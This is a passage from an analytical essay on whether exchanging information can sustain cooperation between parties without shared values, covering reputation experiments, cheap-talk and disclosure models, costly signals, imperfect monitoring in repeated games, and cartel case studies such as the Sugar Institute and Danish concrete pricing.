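None of the studies found that the effect of reputation depended reliably on whether the other people involved were insiders or outsiders. *Trust and cooperation across societies* (Bownds, 2017) describes a study of 17 societies with the same result. This is strong evidence that reputation can encourage cooperation across group lines, but much weaker evidence that it makes those lines unimportant. Republicans and Democrats gave about 4.6 more tickets when their partner could gossip, and about 5.7 more when their partner belonged to their own party. The gap between parties remained even when partners could gossip.

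The first two studies also tested likeness directly. The researchers told some participants that they shared 95 percent of their lifestyle habits with their group and others that they shared only 45 percent. The percentage made no measurable difference to how much participants gave. But it had only a small effect on how strongly they identified with the group, so a deeper resemblance might matter more.

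All the partners in these studies were fictitious, and the prize was a small chance of winning two dollars. In the study of Republicans and Democrats, concern for reputation did not explain why gossip had an effect. The results are still impressively consistent, but they do not show how people would treat an outsider when a lot is at stake.

Reputation within a small group can also work against wider cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* models people who belong to a local group inside a larger one, where cooperation at one level can count as defection at the other. For example, a fisherman who takes more than his share to feed his village may have a good reputation at home but a bad one along the rest of the coast. Accurate information about his catch won't resolve the disagreement, because the village and its neighbours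 judge the same act differently.

### Talking, promising and caring

Talking has a larger effect than anything described so far. In a 1995 review of experiments from 1958 to 1992, David Sally found that letting people talk raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in games played once. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis found an overall effect of d = 1.01 for communication. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages.

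Information is probably not the main reason for these results, so they support the view that information can replace shared values less than they appear to. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even when certain of what the other player will do. Promises seem to be important. The Noba Project's *Cooperation*, a textbook chapter, describes experiments in which groups talked for five minutes before playing. Players who had explicitly promised to cooperate tended to keep their word even when their choices were anonymous, which suggests that they acted from conscience rather than fear of punishment.

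Face-to-face talk also lets people judge each other's honesty and may make them feel like members of one group. So these experiments show that talk helps people who already feel some duty to keep a promise. An organisation or a machine may feel no such duty, so we would need further evidence before applying the results to either.

A person's concern for others also predicts cooperation. Psychologists measure it by asking people to choose how to divide points with someone else, for example 500 each; 550 for themselves and 300 for the other; or 500 for themselves and 100 for the other. According to the Noba Project, people who tend to prefer the equal split take less from a common pool in laboratory experiments and give more to charity outside the laboratory.

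Concern for others can produce cooperation that information could not. In one experiment, participants who imagined a partner's feelings after a painful break-up cooperated more. In a later experiment, some cooperated even after learning that the partner had already defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a known defector gets 1 point less than if she defected, and the defector gets 4 more. That makes sense for someone who values the other's points at more than a quarter of her own, but not for someone who cares only about herself. But the same concern can harm a larger group. When people felt sorry for one member of a group, they were more likely to give to that person instead of to a common pool that would have increased every donation by half.

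People who care about others do not necessarily care only about those who resemble them. In the study of 17 societies, people with a more cooperative disposition favoured their own group less. De Dreu (2023) and his co-authors argue that people come to identify with a group because its members help each other, and that this identification is probably not what made them cooperate in the first place. If so, unlike parties may come to feel some loyalty to each other after cooperating for a while, although these experiments do not show how long that would take.

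### From individuals to organisations and states

In 2003, Wildschut and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups dealing with groups were usually more competitive than individuals dealing with individuals. This can happen even when the groups differ only slightly. In one experiment that the Noba Project describes, researchers told groups that the other groups preferred a different style of painting, and the groups then cooperated less than pairs of individuals doing the same task. Since most of the experiments on reputation and likeness tested individuals, their results may overstate how much companies and governments would cooperate.

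Laboratory players also receive information that rivals would have trouble getting. In Kampala the enforcer saw exactly what both players had done, and the experimenter made sure the penalty took effect. Two hostile governments have to learn such facts from each other, and each may gain by hiding them. The experiments therefore show what people do once they have reliable information and a working penalty, but not whether enemies can obtain either.

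Players in these games also could not use their winnings to attack each other in the next round, so the commitment problems Powell describes could not arise. The stakes were far smaller than those of a war. Reputation may matter much more to a company that depends on repeat customers than to someone playing for a chance at two dollars, so some of these effects could be larger outside the laboratory. But a government that expects one betrayal to bring it a decisive military advantage has less reason to care what later partners will think.

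## Making statements believable between parties with opposed interests

If one side gains by hiding the truth, the other has little reason to believe what it says. This is a serious objection to the claim that information can replace shared values, because people may be able to believe each other only when they already want much the same thing. Exchanging information would then depend on common interests, so it could not replace them. Common interests are a weaker requirement than shared values, since two parties can want the same decision for different reasons, but rivals often lack common interests too.

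### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk means messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from it. Suppose a state and its ally face a threat, and only the state knows how serious it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The ally thinks every value equally likely and must decide how much to spend on defence, also between 0 and 1. The ally wants its spending to match the threat, while the state wants the ally to spend more than that by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the ally's actual spending and the level that side prefers.

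If b = 0.1 and the ally believed any number it heard, a state that knew the threat was 0.5 would report 0.6. But the ally would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the state would exaggerate further, and no exact report would be believable.

A vaguer report can be believed. Suppose the state says only "low" or "high", and the ally takes "low" to mean a threat below 0.3. The ally spends 0.15, the middle of that range, if it hears "low" and 0.65 if it hears "high". If the threat is exactly 0.3, the state would like spending of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 the state does better to say "low", because "high" would make the ally spend more than even the state wants. Above 0.3 it does better to say "high", so it has no reason to lie in either case.

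With more messages, the sender must be indifferent in the same way at every cut between two intervals, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, the N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, N distinguishable intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| b | Largest number of intervals | Cuts | Receiver's average squared error |
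|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.083 |

With b = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6 on the left-hand side and four would give 1.2, so three is the limit. With b = 0.25, two intervals give 1, which is not below 1 as required, so the ally learns nothing from the state's message. Even a small difference in interests reduces precision considerably, since at b = 0.01 the ally can distinguish only seven levels of threat.

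The objection therefore holds for cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel prove, for a wider class of cases, that the receiver can expect to do better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Communication can still fail when preferences are similar. If an ally ignores every message, the state has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the ally is then right to ignore them.

The state itself loses when others can't believe it. With b = 0.1, its average loss is 0.041 when it can say only "low" or "high", but would fall to 0.01 if it could commit in advance to reporting the exact number. Even a party that would gain from lying on a particular day may therefore want a way to prove what it says.

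Announcements about what a party will do can be easier to believe. The friend who prefers Bach, for example, would gain nothing by saying she will be at the Bach concert and then going elsewhere. Promises are harder to judge in the assurance game, because even a player who intends to defect would promise to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, she gets 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if he does not. But if she expects him to believe her, she does better to cooperate, which earns her 5. Talk may well be enough, then, though a nervous partner has some reason to doubt her promise.

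### Evidence that the other side can check

The limit on cheap talk need not apply when the receiver can check what the sender says. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman on commission who wants the customer to buy as much as possible, however bad the product is. He may hide facts or state them vaguely, but he cannot say anything false, perhaps because the customer can try the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom notes that an earlier version of *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) made essentially the same argument.

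For example, suppose that quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, that each is equally likely, and that customers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every salesman kept quiet, customers would pay 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would show proof. The products without proof would then have an average quality of 2, so a salesman with a 3 would show proof as well. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so a salesman with a 2 would also show proof. Only salesmen with a 1 stay quiet, and customers can therefore infer that a product without proof is a 1.

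A salesman wants a larger sale regardless of quality, so the customer learns nothing from his unsupported word. If he provides evidence the customer can check, the customer learns everything that matters, even though the two have no more in common than before.

However, the argument needs strong conditions. Milgrom describes his assumption as extreme, because in effect the customer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of all salesmen have no evidence about their product. Customers then can't tell whether a quiet salesman has no evidence or is hiding a 1 or a 2. They would value his product at about 2.6, so a salesman with a 1 or a 2 would do better to stay quiet. Two parties can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which records each will keep, so that a missing record becomes suspicious.

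A party may also stay silent because disclosure would leave it worse off. If proof costs 1.2 in the same example, salesmen with a 4 or a 5 still gain by showing it, but one with a 3 would be left with only 1.8. He does better to stay silent and receive 2, the average for those who show nothing. Between rivals, the main deterrent may be what the evidence reveals to an enemy, as it would have been for Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Inspections raise the same problem. A party may be willing to reveal something only if the other side does too, and computer programs might be able to enforce that condition.

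A customer knows what a salesman would like to hide. This is harder to know about a state, which may want to look strong to deter an attack or weak to avoid alarming its neighbours. If it refuses to say how many missiles it has, its neighbours cannot tell whether it is hiding a small arsenal or a large one.

Milgrom also considers a customer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. The customer therefore isn't misled, though he doesn't learn everything. The same reasoning would apply to someone who can inspect only ten of a rival's hundred sites and lets the rival choose them.

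*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical studies into those where the sender can withhold information but not lie, and those of cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. Many real statements fall between the two. A company that signs a false declaration, for example, may get away with it or may pay a large fine. The more likely discovery is and the larger the fine, the more closely a signed declaration resembles checkable evidence.

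### Acts that a hostile party would not imitate

A party cannot prove its good intentions, but it may be able to send a costly signal, an act that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. For example, a state that wants to conquer its neighbours gives up more by cutting its offensive forces than a state that only wants to be left alone. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied this theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance at the end of the Cold War.

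*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a version of Kydd's model with two kinds of state. A trustworthy state gets 2 from joint cooperation and 1 from defecting against a cooperator. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates alone. Two trustworthy states are therefore in an assurance game and two hostile ones in a prisoner's dilemma, but each state knows only its own kind. The two states play twice, and the stakes in the first round can be smaller or larger than in the second.

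Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. If trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, everyone will take first-round cooperation as proof of trustworthiness. We can then calculate what a state expects to earn over both rounds from each first move.

| First-round stakes compared with the second | Trustworthy state cooperates | Trustworthy state defects | Hostile state cooperates | Hostile state defects |
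|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the first round matters little, even a hostile state does better to cooperate, because it can exploit the resulting trust later, when the stakes are higher. Cooperating therefore doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. When the first round matters too much, even a trustworthy state is afraid to cooperate. When the stakes are the same in each round, only trustworthy states cooperate in the first, so cooperation is a credible signal of trustworthiness.

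Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that the stakes will ever be suitable. Kydd replied that suitable stakes exist however little the parties trust each other. This is true in the model, but the range of suitable stakes narrows as trust falls, so deep mistrust is more of an obstacle than Kydd's conclusion suggests. If t is the probability that the other state is trustworthy, and t is below one half, the stakes must lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). For t = 1/3 the range is 0.67 to 2, but for t = 0.1 it is only 0.2 to 0.25, and a state that slightly misjudges how far the other trusts it could easily choose a signal that fails.

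Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. They told each player whether she had the payoffs of a trustworthy or a hostile state, and how likely her partner was to be trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds). The stakes in the first round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second.

The signal worked as the model predicts. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes, trustworthy players made nearly 85 percent of these moves, but few players dared to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

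Even so, they cooperated much less than the model predicts. The best rate for such pairs, averaged over all levels of trust, was just over 40 percent. When players knew that two thirds of the others were trustworthy, it reached only 54 percent, although the model predicts full cooperation. Many players were too pessimistic. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 from cooperating first and $0.65 from defecting. Where cooperating was the better choice, trustworthy players who defected guessed their partner's kind correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated.

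Yoder and Haynes point out that diplomats may reason better than students, but the students knew the payoffs and the exact probability that a partner was trustworthy, which governments never know. The experiment therefore gives us good reason to expect costly signals to help, but little reason to rely on a single one.

Rewards and penalties can also make a signal less informative. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* models a state that reciprocates strongly, cooperating when another state cooperates and defecting when it defects. This gives even a hostile state a reason to cooperate, so its cooperation reveals less about what it wants. A party may therefore have to choose between getting cooperation now and learning whether the other side is hostile. It may not need to know if the penalties will last, but it does if they may disappear, for example because the other side is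 growing stronger.

Costly signals give weaker support than checkable evidence to the idea that information exchange can replace shared values. In Kydd's model, they let parties who already prefer mutual cooperation recognise each other. If both parties are hostile, exchanging signals honestly only confirms that they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Becoming alike in order to trade

Becoming more like a potential partner can be a costly signal of trustworthiness. *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* (Leeson, 2008) treats social distance as something people can choose to reduce. Traders often rely on a community to shun anyone who cheats one of its members. Leeson argues that this fails in large and diverse populations, but that outsiders can still gain trust by first adopting some of the practices of the people they want to trade with. He finds evidence for this in trade between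 groups in precolonial Africa.

Suppose that learning a town's customs costs a trader 30. Honest trade then earns her 10 a season, while cheating earns her 25 once, after which she must leave. A cheat who learned the customs would lose 5, but an honest trader is ahead after her fourth season. The town can therefore trust someone who has learned its customs, even if she privately finds them absurd. This signal fails if the same customs also win trust in a second town that has not heard about the cheating in the first. A cheat could then take 50 after spending 30, so towns with similar customs need to warn each other about cheats.

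If Leeson is right, trading partners may resemble each other because they wanted to trade, so their resemblance would not show that trade needs shared values. The experiments on group favouritism cannot show whether he is right, because people were born into their groups or researchers assigned them, so nobody had made an effort to join. His historical evidence probably cannot show it either. A trader who learns local customs also learns how to bargain, whom to ask for help and what will cause offence, which would be useful even if her efforts proved nothing about her honesty.

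### The need for a shared convention

Information exchange does require one kind of similarity, in that both sides must take a message to mean roughly the same thing. In the defence example, suppose the ally put the cut between "low" and "high" at 0.5 instead of 0.3. It would then spend 0.25 on hearing "low" and 0.75 on hearing "high". A state facing a threat of 0.35 would have said "high" under the old cut, but would say "low" if it knew about the change. If it did not know, it would still say "high", and the ally would spend far too much.

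Acts need interpreting too. A state that pulls its troops back from a border may be showing goodwill or preparing to attack somewhere else. Even checkable evidence can mislead if the parties disagree about, for example, which weapons are defensive.

Sharing a convention requires much less than sharing values. Two armies trying to destroy each other can both understand a white flag, and both have reason to keep its meaning clear as long as each may need it again. They don't need to share any other customs. Conventions can still break down under strong temptation, since an army that uses a white flag to set an ambush may win the battle, though it may also make the next surrender much more dangerous.

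All the channels below depend on such conventions, but they differ in what else they require.

| Channel | What it needs | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Interests close enough that exaggeration would backfire | A rough estimate, or which of several good plans a party will follow | Interests are too far apart, or the receiver ignores every message |
| Checkable disclosure | Evidence that is hard to fake and cheap to show, and a receiver who knows what the sender holds and would like to hide | Facts, including bad ones that the receiver infers from silence | Proof is expensive or exposes a weakness, or the sender may have no evidence |
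| Costly signal | An act that costs a hostile party more than a trustworthy one, at suitable stakes | Whether a party prefers mutual cooperation | Hostile parties can afford to imitate it, trustworthy ones dare not send it, or the receiver is too pessimistic |
| Adopted customs | A large investment that a cheat would lose | That a newcomer probably plans to stay and trade honestly | A cheat can use the same customs elsewhere before the news spreads |

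## Checking whether the other side keeps its word

A state may prove its good intentions today and still be tempted to cheat next year. Alan and Fiona, Hume's two farmers, could not make a deal over a single harvest. If they expect to be neighbours for many years, Fiona can help Alan this summer and refuse next summer if he lets her down, so he has a selfish reason to keep his word. But Fiona has to know whether he kept it. She can easily see whether he turns up in her field, but a promise to charge an agreed price or not to build a weapon is much harder to check.

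### Why the next round matters

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. If δ is 0.8, then 10 points in the next round are worth as much as 8 points now. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient or that the next round may not happen. Someone who doesn't mind waiting, but thinks the game has a 20 percent chance of stopping after each round, also has a δ of 0.8.

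Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. If both keep cooperating, each gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5.

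The players don't need to care about each other, but each needs some confidence that the other will cooperate. With δ at 0.8, two players who follow this rule get a total of 15 each, while someone who always defects gets 9 against a player who follows it. A player who follows the rule against a constant defector gets 4, and two constant defectors get 5 each. These are the payoffs of an assurance game, and a player does better on average by following the rule if they think the chance that the other will follow it is above one in seven. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect forever, and neither could do better by changing alone.

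The players also must not know which round will be the last. If they did, either could defect in that round without losing anything later. Neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

### Breaches that stay hidden or come to light late

So far the victim has noticed every breach at once. Suppose instead that she discovers a breach with probability q, and otherwise keeps cooperating. The cheat still gains 2 now, and with probability q he loses 2 in every later round, so his expected loss is 2qδ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if this loss is at least 2, so qδ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). A player who plans to keep cheating until she catches him faces the same threshold.

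Now suppose she discovers every breach, but only after L rounds. The cheat gains 2 in each of the first L rounds, worth 2(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), and loses 2 in each round after that, worth 2δ^L/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain, so δ^L must be at least 0.5.

| How the victim learns of a breach | Smallest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Always, before the next round | 0.50 |
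| With probability 0.5, before the next round | 0.67 |
| With probability 0.1, before the next round | 0.91 |
| Always, after 2 rounds | 0.71 |
| Always, after 5 rounds | 0.87 |
| Always, after 10 rounds | 0.93 |

For example, if a round is a year and δ is 0.8, an agreement can survive a delay of three years (0.8³ = 0.51) but not of four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). A patient party can tolerate fairly poor monitoring, but a government that expects to lose office soon, or a company that may run out of money, needs to know that the other side would quickly catch it cheating.

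Monitoring usually costs something, and a party that is sure of its partner may see no reason to pay for it. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) studied players who decide in each round whether to pay to observe the others. They proved that, for a wide class of games, sufficiently patient players can still cooperate without communicating, however much observation costs. But the patience required depends on that cost, so the result gives little assurance to parties with a discount factor δ of 0.7.

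### False alarms

Evidence can also point to a breach that never happened. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, whose members have to police each other when demand is uncertain. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm secretly produces more, but also if customers buy less.

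Let f be the probability of a false alarm in a round when nobody has cheated. Cooperation gives each player 2 points a round more than a breakdown would and survives each round with probability 1 − f, so keeping it going is worth 2/(1 − δ(1 − f)) points more than a breakdown. Cheating gains 2 points now but raises the chance of a breakdown from f to q, so it brings no net gain if δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). If q is 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent raises this threshold from 0.67 to 0.71.

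The formula also shows that some monitoring is useless. If q is no more than twice f, the threshold is 1 or higher and no player is patient enough. With these payoffs, a test that catches 10% of breaches and gives a false alarm in 5% of honest rounds cannot support cooperation, even though its alarms carry some information.

False alarms are a good reason for milder punishments. With δ at 0.9, q at 0.5 and f at 0.05, players who punish forever average only 2.38 points a round, because a false alarm will sooner or later end their cooperation. If they instead defect for four rounds after each alarm and then resume cooperating, the average rises to 2.73, and cheating still earns less than cooperating. Three rounds of defection would be slightly too few to deter cheating.

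In this situation, the players must punish after some alarms, even though both know that neither has a reason to cheat and that the alarm is probably false. If they dismissed every alarm as bad luck, either could cheat without consequence. Cooperating on noisy evidence therefore means sometimes punishing a player who did not cheat.

### When each side has only its own evidence

Green and Porter's firms at least see the same price, so they all know when a price war is due. Many parties share no such signal. When rivals can give secret discounts, a firm sees only its own sales. After a bad month it cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen, and its rivals don't know that it had a bad month. If it cuts prices in response, they will think the attack was unprovoked. If it trusts them and does nothing, they can cheat without being punished.

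Very patient players (those with δ close to 1) can sometimes cooperate even here without talking. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved this for a two-player prisoner's dilemma, whatever the accuracy of the players' monitoring, provided that their errors are independent. Other theorists have studied players who tell each other what they saw. Aoyagi (2005) describes the first such models, by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima among others, in which all players publicly report their private evidence at the same time. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, found that patient players can then cooperate and will make the reports voluntarily.

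With three or more parties, one way to get honest reports from rivals is to judge each party on what the others report, and to make sure that no witness gains or loses by the verdict. With only two parties there is no neutral witness, but there may be another way to get honest reports. *On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) studies firms that cannot see their rivals' prices or sales. It identifies conditions under which cheap talk allows the firms to collude almost perfectly, while no arrangement without it comes close.

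In a simplified example, two firms, A and B, have agreed on a high price. Each has a good month half the time, and because they sell to the same kind of customer, their results match 90 percent of the time. If A secretly cuts its price, B's chance of a bad month rises only from 50 to 60 percent, and B's results no longer move with A's. B's own sales are far too weak as evidence of cheating, because a bad month is only 1.2 times as likely when A has cut its price.

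Now suppose both firms announce their results at the same moment and start a price war if the announcements differ. When nobody has cheated, the announcements differ 10 percent of the time (f = 0.1). If A cheats, it no longer knows what B will announce. Its best guess is "bad", which is wrong 40 percent of the time (q = 0.4). Cooperation then holds if δ is at least 0.83.

A firm that is keeping its word has no reason to lie about how its month went. If it had a good month, its rival probably did too, so telling the truth gives it the best chance of avoiding a price war. Each announcement is cheap talk, but the other firm's announcement partly checks it. This weakens the earlier objection that rivals can't learn much from each other's words, but only when their evidence is related. Awaya and Krishna's more general version of the result requires the private signals to be strongly correlated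 when the players cooperate and less so when somebody cheats. Two states watching unrelated things would gain nothing from comparing reports in this way.

Reports can also make punishment less necessary. Spector (2015) models firms that have agreed on market shares and tell each other their sales. If one has sold too much because of an unexpected swing in demand, it can give some business back, so the firms have less need for price wars to discipline each other.

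### What cartels did with better information

Cartels are a useful test of these models because each member would rather take its rivals' customers than share the market, and members usually can't enforce their agreement in court. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that collusion tends to break down unless firms can see the prices their rivals actually charge. Economists have since found some evidence for his view.

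The Sugar Institute was a trade association of American sugar refiners, and the government's case against it ended in the Supreme Court in 1936. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) describes how it raised prices without fixing prices, output or market shares. It made its members do business in the same way, so that a price cut would be easy to see. Its members also met to interpret their agreement, to explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and to decide whether anyone had cheated. More accurate sales figures could not have replaced those meetings, because two parties can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there was a breach.

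In *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, Genesove and Mullin note that an association of rivals has less authority over its members' records, and less ability to audit them, than a company's head office has with its divisions.

The Danish government unintentionally gave concrete producers this information about each other. Producers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave large secret discounts, typically about a quarter of the list price or more. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to collect real invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish them roughly every three months, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for these grades instead rose by 15 to 20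 percent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

The change was clearest around the Danish city of Aarhus. The authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994 and the next set on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants near the city rose by 20 to 25 percent, then stayed roughly level. Prices had varied by up to 30 percent around their average at the start, but by only 2 to 4 percent by the end.

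Albaek and his colleagues considered several other explanations. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Plants used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when production was more than 50 percent higher than in 1994. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

The study had no data from before January 1994 and none from regions where the authority published nothing, so the most natural comparisons were impossible. The differences between the three regions help a little. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. That is roughly what we should expect if nearby rivals used the published prices to watch each other.

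Nobody showed that the producers had made an agreement. Publication might have raised prices without any cooperation, because a firm would hesitate to give one builder a large discount if other builders could read about it and ask for the same. So the study is good evidence that the new information changed how firms set prices, but weaker evidence that it did so by helping them detect cheating. The authority formally ended publication in December 1996, after it found that discounts had shrunk only because actual prices had risen.

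The producers had not set up such an exchange themselves. Albaek and colleagues suggest that a firm that gives secret discounts would also misreport its prices, so firms could not believe reports to a trade association without expensive checks. (They add that the authority would probably have objected.) The government's figures came from invoices, so every firm could rely on them without trusting the others.

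This evidence supports fairly well the idea that information exchange can replace shared values, since the firms did not count a rival's profit as a gain for themselves. It is much weaker evidence that exchange works between parties who are unlike each other, because Danish concrete producers share a trade, a language and customers, and can easily guess what a rival is thinking. Builders would also object to calling the result a success, since the firms gained at their expense. Competition law restricts such exchanges for this reason, including those between AI companies.

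### When openness helps the cheat

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about each other. At meetings of the Italian branch of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, the members passed round a calculator. Each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone could see the total and work out its own share but not see a rival's figure. The members were already breaking the law, so they were unlikely to be doing this to comply with competition rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) tried to explain why firms would do it in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*.

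Better information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel set the right price for current conditions. But Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that it also helps each member choose the best way to cheat. Suppose two firms have agreed to stay out of each other's countries, and each always notices if the other enters. Entering brings a one-time gain of 10 if demand there is high and 2 if it is low, which are equally likely. The price war that follows costs the intruder 8. A firm that can't tell whether foreign demand is high or low expects to gain 6, less than the price war would cost, so it stays at home. If demand changes slowly and the firm can see its rival's latest sales, it will wait until demand is high and then enter, gaining 10.

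In this example the sales figures don't help the firms catch an intruder, so they can only do harm. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version of this result, in which firms that see more about their rivals' prices and sales must be more patient to keep to such an agreement. In another case they study, where intrusion is harder to notice, cooperation is easiest with an intermediate amount of information. If the firms see too little, they can try to break in without much risk, and if they see too much, they can time the attempt perfectly.

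The European copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, seems to fit. Its five to nine members sold 65 to 80 percent of the tubes in a market worth about €1 billion, and tried to protect each other's home markets. Until at least 1995 each country required its own label on the tubes, which made foreign sales easy to spot. At first the members gave their individual sales figures to one man, who put them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998 a statistical bureau collected the figures and returned only totals, so the cartel was sharing less detail even though it could easily have shared more.

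A simpler explanation is that firms report more willingly when rivals won't see their figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky admit this, but note that outside auditors checked members' sales in some other cartels, so those cartels did not depend on willingness alone. The wider pattern is suggestive at best. Three of four cartels that relied heavily on blurred information divided markets by territory or customer, compared with 10 of 20 others, a difference that is not statistically significant. In related work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that full openness is best under certain conditions, for example for some competing firms with straight-line demand curves.

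A detected bidding ring in Japan, whose members fixed their bids in advance, gives more direct support. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied how the ring kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose when it feared they might defect. A member who tries to undercut the winning bid without knowing it may bid too high and still lose the contract. An intermediary can go further and decide what to reveal each time. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, model a pricing algorithm that does this for competing firms, and find that it maximises their joint profit by hiding the exact level of demand or cost above a certain point.

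If there are only two parties, reporting just a total doesn't keep their individual figures secret, since each can subtract its own to find the other's. *Information exchange in cartels* mentions that the Japanese competition authority refused to allow even totals in the titanium sponge industry for this reason.

The Danish and copper cases are consistent. Concrete producers near Aarhus competed for the same builders and couldn't see a rival's discount without invoice prices, whereas the copper firms already knew when a foreigner had entered their market. So before two rivals exchange a piece of information, they should ask whether the victim of a breach would need it to notice the breach, or whether it would mainly help a cheat choose the best time to break the agreement.

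### Making a breach costly

Even perfect monitoring won't deter cheating if nobody punishes it. Let g be what a cheat gains immediately and ℓ what he loses in each later round. Cooperation requires δ to be at least g/(g + qℓ), which gives the earlier results when g and ℓ are both 2. If the cheat loses only 0.5 a round, δ must be at least 0.8, even when the victim notices every breach immediately. If ℓ is 2 but a single betrayal earns 20 points instead of 5, δ must be at least 0.89. If the betrayal leaves the victim too weak to respond, ℓ is zero and neither patience nor information will help. Powell found the same commitment problem when power shifts suddenly.

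The victim must also be willing to carry out the threat. After a breach, permanent defection gives each player a payoff of 1 a round, when cooperating would give each of them 3. The cheat can therefore apologise and suggest a fresh start, and the victim will be tempted to accept. If the cheat expects this, the threat doesn't deter him.

A better punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after a breach the cheat must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 5 in that round instead of 3, so she has no reason to skip the punishment. The cheat gets 0 instead of 3, which deters him if 3δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 0.67. Once he has cheated, he will also accept the penalty if refusing only postpones it and δ is above one third. This threat is more believable, but its threshold is somewhat higher, 0.67 instead of 0.5.

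Punishment is harder to arrange when someone other than the victim has to carry it out. The enforcers in Kampala, for example, let about two thirds of defectors go unpunished. Deterrence depends on the probability, q, that others discover the breach *and* act on it. If inspectors catch 90 percent of breaches but the other parties respond to only a third of them, q is 0.3 rather than 0.9, and the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.77. Better inspections could raise q to 0.33 at most, while a reliable response, such as shunning by a whole network of merchants, would raise it to 0.9.

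The Sugar Institute's members often knew about cheating but did little about it. Genesove and Mullin found that some refiners cheated and that retaliation was limited, partly because of the refiners' contracts with their selling agents. The agreement still raised prices, so a cartel can apparently survive some cheating with fairly mild punishments. This agreement might not have survived if one secret price cut could have put the other refiners out of business.

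## Judging the record of trade and peace between unlike communities

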